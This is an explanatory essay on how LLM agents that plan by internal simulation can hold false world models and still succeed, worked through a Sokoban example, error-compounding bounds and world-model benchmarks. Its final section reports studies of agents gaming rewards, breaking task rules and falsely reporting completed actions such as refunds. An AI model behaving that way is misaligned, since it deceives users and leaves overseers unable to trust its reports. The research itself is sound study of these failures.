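# Why LLM agents that plan by internal simulation can reinforce wrong world models and succeed for the wrong reasons

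## Planning in the head and planning with feedback

An LLM agent is a computer program in which a large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text piece by piece, chooses actions in an environment such as a website, a software project or a puzzle. Code called the harness passes the model's actions to the environment and adds the results to the model's input. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent by this loop of acting, observing the effect and using the feedback to adapt what it does next.

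An agent can also plan a whole task before acting, by predicting in its reasoning what each action will do. This is appealing because real experience is expensive, limited and often irreversible, as *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes. An agent that sends a payment, for example, cannot always get it back. But the agent's predictions may be wrong. *Thinking by Doing* (Shu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that training agents to plan without feedback risks reinforcing false beliefs about the environment, so that an agent does well where it trained and fails elsewhere.

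### A Sokoban board

Sokoban is a Japanese computer game from the early 1980s in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares called goals. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square further if the square beyond is free, and the player steps into the square the box left. If a wall or another box is in the way, nothing moves. The player can push boxes but not pull them. The puzzle ends when every box is on a goal.

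The board below has a single box. It comes, with slightly different symbols, from an example prompt in Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*

```
        0 1 2 3 4 5
   0    # # # # # #
   1    # . # # # #
   2    # . P # # #
   3    # . B # . #
   4    # . . G . #
   5    # # # # # #
```

Here # is a wall, a dot is empty floor, P is the player, B is the box and G is the goal. Positions are given as (row, column), counting from zero. The player starts at (2,2), the box is at (3,2) and the goal is at (4,3). Four moves solve the puzzle. Down pushes the box to (4,2) and brings the player to (3,2). Left and Down take the player round to (4,1), and Right pushes the box onto the goal.

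Other moves make the game unwinnable. Suppose the player walks round the box first (Left, Down, Down, Right) and then goes Up. This pushes the box to (2,2), with walls above it at (1,2) and to its right at (2,3). The player would have to stand at (1,2) to push the box down or at (2,3) to push it left. The player can still move, but no sequence of moves will free the box.

### States, transitions and world models

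A state is a full description of the environment at one moment. On this board, it consists of the positions of the walls, the goal, the player and the box. A transition is the change of state that an action causes. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard notation of automated planning. A task has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a starting state s₀, a set of goal states G, and a transition function γ, where γ(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s. A plan is a list of actions a₁, …, a_T. It is valid if the rules permit each action in the state where it occurs and the last state is in G.

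A planning agent has only an approximation of the environment's transition function γ. This approximation is its world model, which consists of whatever in the agent lets it predict transitions. Part of the model may appear in the agent's written reasoning ("the box will now be at (4,2)"), and part may exist only in the network's weights and activations.

Some researchers use "world model" more narrowly, to mean a separate component. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) defines it as a learned surrogate for the transition function. Van Duijn and colleagues describe WorldCoder, a system in which an LLM writes the transition function as a Python program that an ordinary planning algorithm then runs. People can read and check such a program. The agents that Shu and colleagues trained have no separate world model. One network both predicts what will happen and chooses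 what to do, which *From Tokens to States* (2026) treats as a defining feature of LLMs. Adjusting the network to improve its choice of actions therefore changes the same weights that produce its predictions.

Here, s is a true state and ŝ is a predicted one. In internal simulation, the agent predicts ŝ₁ from s₀ and its first action, then ŝ₂ from ŝ₁ and its second action, and so on to the end of the plan. Only s₀ comes from the environment. With feedback, the agent still predicts, but each prediction starts from a state observed in the environment.

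Sokoban is an easy case because the printed board shows the whole state. Many environments show the agent only part of the state, called an observation. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) adds that a realistic state may be too large to write into a prompt, in which case the model predicts from a description that omits facts the next state depends on.

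### The same board, planned twice

Suppose an agent's world model is correct except that it predicts a push will move the box but leave the player in place. Asked for a complete plan, the agent reasons that it will still be at (2,2) after the first push, so it needs three steps (Left, Down, Down) to get to the left side of the box. Its plan has five actions.

| Action | Predicted player | Actual player | Predicted box | Actual box |
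|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | (2,2) | (3,2) | (4,2) | (4,2) |
| Left | (2,1) | (3,1) | (4,2) | (4,2) |
| Down | (3,1) | (4,1) | (4,2) | (4,2) |
| Down | (4,1) | (4,1), blocked by the wall | (4,2) | (4,2) |
| Right | (4,1) | (4,2) | (4,3), goal | (4,3), goal |

The plan works even though the agent mispredicts the player's position after four of the five actions. The bottom wall blocks the surplus step, and by the second push the player happens to be where the agent predicted. This is a spurious success, in which the agent completes the task with a plan based on false predictions about the environment. Someone who checked only whether the box reached the goal would miss these errors.

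The success depends on how the environment treats a blocked move. In the version of the game described above, walking into a wall carries no penalty. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues apply a stricter rule, under which one action that the current state does not permit invalidates the whole plan. If walking into a wall counted as such an action, the fourth step would have exposed the mistake.

Now the same agent, with the same fault, plays one move at a time. It goes Down and predicts that the player will be at (2,2), but the environment returns the real board, with the player at (3,2). From there, the agent goes Left and then Down to reach the left side of the box, and both times the board matches its prediction. It then goes Right and pushes the box onto the goal on the fourth move. Its prediction for this last push is wrong again, but the push has already solved the puzzle.

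The feedback has repaired the plan, but it may not have repaired the world model. The agent could correct the plan just by reading each new board and planning from there, and it might make the same false prediction at the next push.

In practice, the two ways of working differ less sharply. Shu and colleagues let their interactive agents put several actions into one turn, so those agents also simulate internally, over shorter stretches. Agents that can observe their environment also don't always do so. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that, given enough turns, an agent that can act and observe need never do worse than one that must plan everything beforehand, since it can always plan in its head and then carry out the plan. In their experiments, however, the best combination of model and method solved 78% of the solvable tasks by writing a complete plan, while the best one acting step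 by step solved 40%. The environment acknowledged each action but showed the state only on request, and the agents mostly acted without requesting it.

### Reward for the outcome

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times. Each attempt, including its reasoning and actions, is called a rollout and receives a numerical score called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the text of rollouts that scored better than expected more probable and the text of those that scored worse less probable. Shu and colleagues, for example, collected 256 rollouts at a time, eight for each of 32 puzzles, adjusted the model, and then collected new ones.

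An outcome reward depends only on whether the agent completed the task. In Shu and colleagues' experiments, the reward also depended on the answer's format and included a small penalty for invalid actions, but no part of it measured whether the predicted states matched the real ones.

They trained agents in two ways. In whole-plan training, which they call monolithic reasoning, the model writes its entire plan before the environment executes any of it. In interactive training, the model acts over several turns, initially up to 30, and receives the resulting state after each. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same contrast formally. In conventional reinforcement learning for LLMs, the complete response counts as a single action, after which the episode ends. In agentic reinforcement learning, the model takes many actions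 and receives new observations between them. Whole-plan training has the single-action form, so the training algorithm treats the five moves in the table above, and all the reasoning that led to them, as one action with one score.

Interactive training can also use outcome reward. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), the environment gives a single score between 0 and 1 after the last turn. So the two kinds of training can use the same kind of reward, but they differ in what the model can read while it works.

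### Other environments, and what "unseen" means

Besides Sokoban, four environments come up repeatedly in this research:

- In Maze, the agent walks from one corner of a grid of corridors to the open square farthest away.
- In Gymnasium's *Taxi*, the agent drives around a 5×5 grid, picks up a passenger and delivers them to one of four marked points.
- In Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake* (usually written FrozenLake), the agent crosses ice to a goal without falling into a hole, and may slip in a direction it did not choose.
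- In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores, such as finding an object and putting it away, in a house that it knows only through text.

When researchers report that an agent fails in "unseen" environments, they may mean one of three things. The mildest is a new layout with the same rules and difficulty as the training puzzles. Shu and colleagues set aside 256 such layouts for each environment. A harder one is a bigger task with the same rules. Shu and colleagues trained agents on 7×7 Sokoban boards with two boxes, then tested them on 10×10 boards with two boxes and 7×7 boards with three. The third is a different game with new rules, as when Chen and colleagues tested a Sokoban-trained agent on FrozenLake.

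How strongly a failure suggests a wrong world model depends on what the test changes. If the rules change, even an agent with a perfect model of the old game may fail, so failure is weak evidence that the agent had learned anything false. Harder settings usually need longer plans, which give even a fairly accurate agent more chances to make a mistake. Failure on new layouts of the same difficulty has the fewest other explanations, although an agent that had only memorised solutions would also fail there.

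Chen and colleagues use "unseen" in yet another way, to describe environments whose states resemble little in a model's original training text. An environment can still be "unseen" in this sense after an agent has trained in it for a thousand steps, so "unfamiliar" is a clearer word.

### The claim in six premises

Shu and colleagues write that simulation without interaction carries a risk of "reinforcing self-generated and erroneous environmental knowledge", which ends in spurious success: strong results in the training environment and failure in unseen ones. The claim appears in their introduction, as one of three reasons for a new training method, and their main support for it is a gap in success rates, with whole-plan training reaching 49% on ordinary Sokoban boards and 2% on the larger ones. A gap like that could have several causes. For theirs to be the right one, six things have to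 hold:

1. The agent plans on predicted transitions.
2. Some of the predictions are wrong.
3. Nothing corrects them during planning.
4. Some plans that rest on them still succeed.
5. Reward strengthens the wrong predictions along with the plan.
6. The wrong predictions then fail in unseen environments.

Whole-plan training nearly guarantees premises 1 and 3. The model may reread its reasoning and catch a mistake, but it gets no new evidence from the environment until the plan is complete. The remaining questions are empirical: how often the model's predictions are wrong, and how often a plan succeeds despite them.

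Premises 4 and 6 are also in tension, because the same error must let the plan succeed in training and make it fail elsewhere. The small board shows that one error can do both. If the wall square at (5,1) is changed to floor and everything else stays the same, the faulty agent predicts the same states as before and writes the same five actions. But the third Down now moves the player into the new square instead of being blocked by the wall. The wall beside that square then blocks the final Right, so the box stays at (4,2), one push from the goal.

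On the original board, rollouts with the five-move plan and the correct four-move plan earn the same outcome reward, so the reward does not favor the accurate prediction over the false one. This is weaker than premise 5, which is that training makes the false prediction more likely than it was before.

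## How prediction errors enter a simulated plan and build up

The faulty agent in the Sokoban example had to plan only five moves. A longer plan needs more predictions, and each one can go wrong.

If an agent predicts each transition correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all H transitions of a plan right with probability p^H. With p = 0.98, this is about 0.55 for a 30-step plan and 0.30 for a 60-step plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same model to show that the chance of a flawless run drops to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. The chance falls to 50% after about 34 steps at 98% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy allows a much longer plan.

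Now suppose the agent sees the real state after every five steps. It makes as many wrong predictions as before, and its chance of getting through 30 steps without one is still 0.55, but each mistake now affects at most the rest of its block of five. If a wrong state stays wrong until the next observation, the agent's predicted state is correct at 94% of the steps on average, compared with 74% for an agent that simulates all 30 steps without observing. At the last step, the predicted state is correct 90% of the time, compared with 55%.

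Observing after every move does not prevent mistakes that the agent cannot undo. On the small Sokoban board, an agent that wrongly expects to be able to free the box from (2,2) will push it there and see that it is stuck only after the push. If one wrong prediction in four leads to such a move, each step has a 0.5% chance of ruining the task. The chance of getting through 30 steps without ruin is then 0.995^30, or about 0.86, however often the agent looks.

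Only a correct prediction made beforehand can prevent an irreversible mistake. Li and colleagues tested such predictions in WebShop, a simulated online shop where checking out ends the episode. Before checking out, the agent used a separate world model to predict whether the purchase would meet the request, and kept shopping if the prediction was no. With up to ten checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29% to 35%. GPT-4-turbo's rose from 18% to 33% with up to two checks, but only to 29% with up to ten.

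### Errors that carry over

The formula p^H assumes that each prediction is independent of the others. In a simulated plan, however, a wrong state carries over into the predictions that follow. The faulty Sokoban agent got the player's position wrong after four of its five moves. Only the two errors at the pushes came from its false belief that the player stays put during a push. In the other two, the agent reasoned correctly about the move but started from the wrong position. For example, it reasoned that a player at (2,2) who goes left will be at (2,1), which is true, but the player was not at (2,2).

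The agent's accuracy therefore depends on how it is measured. Sinha and colleagues count a step as accurate if the new state follows correctly from the model's previous state, even if that previous state was wrong. By this measure, the faulty agent was right on three of its five moves, but its predicted state was right after only one. That prediction was right by luck, because errors cancelled out at the bottom wall.

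Errors also aren't independent when they share a cause. An agent with a false belief about pushing will be wrong about every push and right about every walk. On boards with long corridors, its average accuracy might be 98%, the same as that of an agent that errs at random on one move in fifty, so you can't tell them apart by average accuracy. Trying again can help the agent with random errors, because they differ from one attempt to the next, but the agent with the false belief repeats its error each time. Shu and colleagues' claim about false beliefs concerns the agent that repeats its error.

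### What planning in a wrong model can cost

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, puts an upper bound on how much an agent can lose by planning in a wrong model. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces it to a 2002 paper by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh.

The lemma compares the real environment with a model that has the same states and actions. The agent collects a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Two numbers limit how wrong the model can be:

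- ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward at any state.
- ε_T is the largest error in predicting the next state. For each state, one adds up the absolute differences between the real and the predicted probability of every possible next state. The sum is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if they do not overlap at all.

A policy is any rule for choosing actions, and a fixed list of actions counts as one. Over H steps, the total reward that the model predicts for a policy differs from the real total by at most

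ε_R·H + ε_T·H(H − 1)/4.

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, because an error in an early transition can affect the reward at every later step. Textbooks more often give the version for endless tasks, in which a discount factor β below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The bound is then ε_R/(1 − β) + β·ε_T/(2(1 − β)²).

An agent that picks the policy with the highest estimated value can fall short of the best policy by up to twice the bound, because its model may underestimate the best policy and overestimate the chosen one, each by the full bound.

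Lobel and Parr tighten the bound by tracking how much the real and predicted distributions still overlap after t steps. The overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t. For a model that gives the true next state a probability of 0.98, ε_T is 0.04 and the overlap is at least 0.98^t, the same expression as in the simple model. If the only reward is for having solved the puzzle at the end, the predicted and real success rates of a 30-step plan differ by at most 1 − 0.98^30, or 0.45. Doubling this gives 0.91, so the bound guarantees little, because the plan that looks best could still succeed up to 91 percentage points less often than the best one available. For a five-step plan, the gap is at most 19 percentage points.

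These are worst cases. Lobel and Parr use a two-state example, with reward in only one state, to show that their bound can be reached. In one version of the environment, the agent stays in the rewarding state forever, and in the other it has a small chance at each step of moving to the unrewarded state, which it cannot leave. The worst case is an irreversible error. An agent that can recover may lose far less.

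The lemma's main assumption is also hard to meet. ε_T must bound the model's error for every state the policy could reach and every action it could take, including untested ones. The faulty Sokoban agent predicts walking perfectly, but its predictions for pushes never match what happens, so its ε_T is 2 and the lemma gives no useful guarantee. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version that needs only the average error on the model's training data, but adds a penalty for how far the agent's policy differs from the one that collected the data. Planning tends to increase that difference because it looks for something better than what the data contain.

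The lemma applies only loosely to LLM agents. It assumes that the agent weighs all possible outcomes by probability, but an LLM that plans in its reasoning usually imagines one sequence at a time.

### Why a planner tends to pick plans its model overrates

Errors also enter when the planner chooses between plans. It takes the plan its model rates highest, which favors plans that the model overrates. Suppose there are ten plans, each with a 50% chance of success, and the model's estimate for each is independently 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low with equal chance. The estimates are right on average, but in 1,023 cases out of 1,024 at least one plan is rated 0.7, so the planner picks a plan with that rating. The agent's predicted success rate is then 70%, while its real success rate is still 50%.

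Researchers call this model exploitation. Something similar happens when an LLM drafts a plan in its reasoning, finds that the imagined box ends up in a corner, and tries another plan. It finally writes a plan that works in its own simulation. Suppose an agent wrongly believed that the player can pull boxes. Pulling would seem to solve many otherwise difficult boards, so its plans would keep relying on the false rule. An agent that wrongly believed that boxes cannot slide along a wall would avoid such moves and would only miss some good plans. A planner therefore acts on its optimistic errors more often than on its pessimistic ones.

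The best-known case comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). They trained a neural network to imitate a level of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs at the player, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives. The network predicted a compressed version of the next frame and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the network's simulation. The controller got high scores there partly by moving in ways that extinguished the fireballs, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes is impossible in the real game.

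Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the dream less predictable by raising the "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly the network samples the next frame. The controller could then no longer rely on any particular flaw. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), their companion paper, reports that a controller trained this way survived for 1,092 time steps on average in the real game, where 750 counted as solving it. So an agent can learn a lot in a flawed model if something stops it from exploiting the flaws.

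Theory suggests that the problem is general. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. The paper proves that such pairs are essentially unavoidable when the agent has a large set of policies to choose from, but not that a given planner will act on one. It also derives a "safe horizon", a plan length within which an agent can avoid a milder form of exploitation.

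Recent work on robots and vehicles has found the problem in practice. *CriticJEPA* (2026) compares it to adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool an image classifier, because the search drifts towards unusual inputs where the model's predictions are too optimistic. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested published world models that predict compressed images and found that planners sometimes chose plans that relied on such errors, which the models could not detect. *SAFER* (2026), on autonomous driving, lists the usual remedies: starting short simulations from real data, training several models and comparing them, or subtracting reward where the model is uncertain. These remedies keep the agent close to situations the model predicts well, so it misses any better plan that lies further away.

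In Ha and Schmidhuber's setting, the dream supplied the controller's score, so a trick that worked only in the dream still raised that score. In the whole-plan training that Shu and colleagues tested, the model simulates the plan but the real environment executes and scores it, so a plan that works only in the simulation gets no reward for success. Exploitation can therefore explain why an agent's plans fail, but outcome reward could strengthen only the errors that don't prevent a plan from succeeding.

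### How accurately LLMs predict transitions

Li and colleagues measured how often LLMs correctly predict the next state in five text environments: ALFWorld, WebShop, SciWorld (simple science experiments), TextWorld (text adventure games) and StableToolBench (calls to software tools). The model read the real history up to some point and the next action, then had to predict the environment's exact response and whether the task was now complete. The first two columns give the best result among seven general models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last column is for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that the researchers trained on tens of thousands of recorded interactions from each environment.

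| Environment | Best general model, no examples | Best general model, three examples | Small model trained on transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 65% | 77% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | 57% | 73% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 18% | 49% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 59% | 66% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

Exact matching is a harsh test because it counts a response as wrong if it says the same thing in other words. Li and colleagues therefore also let agents act inside the trained world model and then replayed their actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these replays by the agents' success rate when they acted directly in the real environment. Averaged over seven agents, the ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop.

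The TextWorld result is a reason not to take p^H literally. At 70.6% accuracy per step, the formula gives an 18% chance of predicting even five steps correctly, yet replayed plans did nearly as well as plans made with real feedback. Many of the "wrong" predictions must have differed only in wording or been mistaken about details that the plan did not need. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, concludes that no theory yet predicts how performance declines with task length.

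The WebShop simulation drifted because the world model had to invent search results, the part of the environment that was hardest to predict. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from one real set of results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The ratios also depended on which agent was acting. The world model had learned from GPT-4o's behavior, and in SciWorld the ratio was only 0.70 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, which took actions that GPT-4o rarely would. This is an example of the penalty in the second version of the simulation lemma.

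*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gives the model all the information it needs to predict the result of an action: the complete current state of a software environment, such as a booking system, the action, and the program code that carries it out. The model must predict the response message and every change to the stored data. Seven leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got the new state right almost every time when the action changed nothing. On a larger test with 100 cases for each number of changes, they were right in 53–81% of cases with one change, 22–39% with two and 1–6% with five.

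The test itself causes part of this collapse. Some changes include the time the program ran, which no model could know, and such values appear in about a quarter of the failures with three or more changes. The number of changes also doesn't measure difficulty very well, since models did better when one action made many changes of the same form, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar.

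But many errors were plain mispredictions. Models often predicted an action's main effect and missed its side effects, much as the faulty Sokoban agent predicts the box's move but not the player's. Some errors look like false beliefs about how such systems work. In one case, the prompt said that a task was "in progress", but DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted that an attempt to complete it would fail because it was already complete. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model relied on its general knowledge of task-management software, which often prevents users from completing a task twice. In another case, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 all predicted that a program would reject the same valid map coordinates, which would be unlikely if their errors were random.

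Such errors can stay hidden even from an agent that gets feedback. For four of the seven models, 50–64% of the wrong predicted states with three or more changes were paired with an exactly correct response message. An agent that compared its predicted message with the real one would have seen no difference in those cases.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen models, covers a wider range of tasks. Models predicted what real terminals, websites, phones and other systems would return, and another LLM compared each prediction with the true response and scored it out of 100. GPT-5.4 averaged 58 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 57. The highest score by any model was 70 for calls to external tools and 68 for software engineering, but only 38 for web search. These scores are quality ratings, not probabilities, so they cannot be used as p.

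All of these models clearly make some wrong predictions, as premise 2 requires, especially in environments with many interacting parts or unpredictable content. None of the three studies tests Sokoban, whose rules are far simpler, and newer models may do better. The errors are also not inevitable, since Li and colleagues' small model reached almost perfect accuracy in ALFWorld with enough examples of real transitions.

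### Whether reasoning models catch their own mistakes

One objection is that current reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, review their steps and often correct them before committing to a plan. If they catch their own errors, premise 3 fails even without feedback.

Sinha and colleagues provide the best evidence for this objection. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of several common words, then listed words one after another and asked for the running total. The models had the plan and the rules, so they could fail only by carrying them out incorrectly. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first word, but the chance that all its totals so far were correct fell below 50% within 15 turns.

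Some of this decline came from the model's own mistakes. The researchers replaced its earlier answers with their own and controlled what share of them were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and this was also true of larger models. An early mistake therefore passed on a wrong total and also made new mistakes more likely. Reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

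Reasoning also lengthened the calculations models could complete in a single answer. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not reliably add more than six numbers, while its reasoning version, R1, could add over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would have made about one error per 10,000 steps. These figures support premise 1 because they suggest that a model needs to write out intermediate states to follow a long sequence. It might still recall the solution to a familiar puzzle without simulating anything. The figures also show that careless errors over 30 or 60 steps need not be a serious problem for a strong reasoning model.

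However, the models in this experiment had the correct rules. A model with a false rule can apply it 2,000 times without a slip and be wrong every time. It also checks its work with that rule, so the faulty Sokoban agent would predict that the player stays put after a push no matter how many times it reviewed its plan. Sampling several answers and taking the majority has the same weakness, since it removes random errors but not errors the samples share.

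Rechecking can expose a false rule if the rule conflicts with other information in the model's context, such as a description of the game, but it may not do so even then. The models in EnvSimBench had the program code to check against. When Liu and colleagues repeated their main test with reasoning switched on, DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 10% to 19% on actions that changed the state, but the best model improved only from 23% to 25% and GPT-5.4 did not improve.

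Telling a model to check itself doesn't always help. Sinha and colleagues asked models to verify the previous total before adding the next number. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the extra text from checking made them run out of room sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

*TurnBench-MS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models recover from a false belief about a rule. In its game, the player must find a three-digit code by proposing codes to several "verifiers", each of which applies a hidden rule and returns pass or fail. The researchers knew the rules, so they could find where a model first drew a wrong conclusion about a verifier and see whether the model ever corrected it.

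| Model | First errors never corrected | Games won with an uncorrected error | Games won with no error or all errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (high) | 53% | 32% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 13% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 8% | 91% |

All three are reasoning models from 2025, and the game they played gives feedback every round, unlike whole-plan training. The figures probably overstate how often the models kept their errors, because "never corrected" includes cases where the model did not mention that verifier's rule again. These cases make up most of the total for each model. The model may have revised its conclusion without writing it down, and the automatic analysis missed about 14% of the conclusions that models did write down. Still, the much lower win rates suggest that many of the errors remained. A false belief did not always prevent a win, since o4-mini won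 nearly a third of the games in which it never corrected one.

Premise 3 therefore holds only in part. Reasoning models can catch many of their slips without feedback, and a strong model's simulation may stay consistent for a very long time. But these models cannot reliably catch a mistaken rule, because a simulation that follows the wrong rule perfectly contains no inconsistency to find.

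## What it means to succeed for the wrong reasons

An agent may complete its task without ever noticing its mistake. Premise 4 is that some plans succeed even though they rest on false predictions. To test this premise, we have to distinguish plans that rest on a false prediction from cases where the agent holds a false belief that doesn't affect its plan.

### A definition

A rollout is a spurious success if it meets three conditions:

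1. The agent's actions complete the task in the real environment.
2. At least one predicted state ŝₜ differs from the real state sₜ.
3. The agent's case for the plan needs the detail that it got wrong. Without that detail, the agent could not work out that the plan reaches the goal.

The faulty Sokoban agent meets all three conditions. It predicts that the player stays put after a push, and it needs a position for the player to work out any later move. An agent that mistook the floor at (3,4) for a wall would also represent every state incorrectly, but it would fail condition 3 because its plan never goes near that square.

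Shu and colleagues call a success spurious only if the agent also fails in unseen environments, so premise 6 is part of what they mean by the phrase. The three conditions above concern a single rollout, so a success can meet them regardless of what happens later.

*Reasoning on the Manifold* (2026) defines spurious success differently. It studies diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked words over several passes, and counts a correct answer as spurious if the reasoning is unstable, meaning that the model fills in parts of it differently when they are masked. In one example, the model calculates the cost per contact instead of the cost per pair, and the two numbers happen to match. This test is better suited to catching careless errors, because a model that has consistently learned something false might restore the same mistake every time and pass.

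### Three ways to win with a false belief

Here is the small Sokoban board again. The shortest solution is Down, Left, Down, Right.

```
        0 1 2 3 4 5
   0    # # # # # #
   1    # . # # # #
   2    # . P # # #
   3    # . B # . #
   4    # . . G . #
   5    # # # # # #
```

**The plan never uses the false belief.** Suppose an agent knows how pushing works but also believes that a player who steps directly away from a box pulls it along. It can still write the four-move solution. The player never steps directly away from the box in those moves, so every prediction comes true and the success is not spurious. The belief is still dangerous, because on the same board the agent might push the box up to (2,2), expecting to pull it out again, and lose the game.

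**Two errors cancel.** The faulty agent could have a second false belief, that a walking player slides until a wall or a box stops it, as if on ice.

| Action | Predicted player | Actual player |
|---|---|---|
| Down (push) | (2,2) | (3,2) |
| Left | (2,1) | (3,1) |
| Down | (4,1), after sliding two squares | (4,1) |
| Right (push) | (4,1) | (4,2) |

The first error puts the player one row too high, and the second moves it one row too far. The resulting plan is still the shortest solution, so comparing it with the best possible plan would not reveal either error.

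**An extra step does no harm in this level.** With only its original false belief, the agent writes five moves, one too many, and the bottom wall blocks the extra step. Unnecessary walking is often harmless in Sokoban because the player can usually walk back. It is riskier in FrozenLake, where one step too many can end in a hole.

### Luck or harmless simplification

Every practical world model leaves things out, and many omissions do no damage. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when a wrong model is as good as the true one. They considered planners that estimate the value of a state, meaning the reward the agent can expect from there on. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a value to each state, the planner computes the average of

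r + β·v(s′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and β is the discount factor. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same result for all of them. A model may thus predict the wrong next state at no cost, as long as the wrong state is worth as much as the right one.

Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or value functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models. With all policies and all value functions, only the true model is left. The small board gives an idea of how slowly the set shrinks. It has ten floor squares, so there are 90 ways to place the player and the box, and a model of the transitions has 32,040 free parameters. Suppose the model must give correct results for four independent policies, enough to cover all four actions, and for k independent value functions. By their formula, at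 most 90 × (360 − 4k) parameters remain free. With ten value functions this bound is still 28,800, and it reaches zero only with 90.

This suggests testing the agent on a changed version of the task where a correct plan would still work, without changing the agent's beliefs. If the agent still succeeds, its error is a harmless simplification for tasks of that kind, but if it fails, its earlier success was luck.

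Turning the wall at (5,1) into floor is such a change, because the four-move solution still works. The agent with one false belief now fails, as shown earlier. The agent with two false beliefs expects to slide past (4,1), finds no way to stop there and wrongly concludes that the puzzle has no solution. Both agents had succeeded before by luck. Mistaking (3,4) for wall is harmless here because no solution needs that square. The belief in pulling is an intermediate case, because it did not affect the four-move plan but will matter on any board where pulling looks useful.

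Whether a false belief is harmless depends on the range of tasks. When the training tasks cover a narrow range, an agent can succeed as often with many false models as with the true one. The theory does not show that training finds such models. It also concerns agents that use a separate model to estimate values, and the agents that Shu and colleagues trained have no such model.

### Four related problems

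To an outside observer, *shortcut learning* is the phenomenon that looks most like spurious success. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. They trained a network to tell stars from moons using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left. The network classified them by position rather than shape. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the positions changed.

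An agent can use a shortcut without predicting what its actions will do. For example, a Sokoban agent could memorise opening moves that suit most training boards. It would do well in training and badly elsewhere, a pattern Shu and colleagues call spurious success, but it would not have a false world model. Success rates alone therefore cannot show whether this pattern comes from a false world model or from a shortcut that involves no prediction.

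*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines *reward hacking* as getting a high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the intended task. The faulty Sokoban agent, by contrast, does put the box on the goal. A reward hacker may also understand its situation correctly. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), researchers planted exploitable shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and judged that seven frontier agents hacked the reward in 57.1% of runs, often while recognising that the result was invalid. Prompts that stressed validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Because the shortcuts were planted, these figures do not show how common reward hacking is in ordinary work.

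*Corrupt success* means completing a task while breaking the rules for how to do it. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, studied GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for an airline and an online shop. Using GPT-5 as the judge, they found such violations in 27–78% of successes, depending on the model and domain. Some of these cases may also be spurious successes. An agent that tells a customer about a nonexistent policy but still makes the right booking may have planned on a false belief about the rules, whereas an agent that skips a required check may know the rules and ignore them.

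*False success* is an agent's false report that it has finished a task. The task has failed, so this is not a spurious success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 attempts by eight recent models on tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Of the 1,730 failures, 616 (36%, or about 6% of all attempts) ended with a message claiming that the agent had completed an action, such as a refund, when it had not. The share of failures that ended this way ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason about why the action should have worked without checking whether it had.

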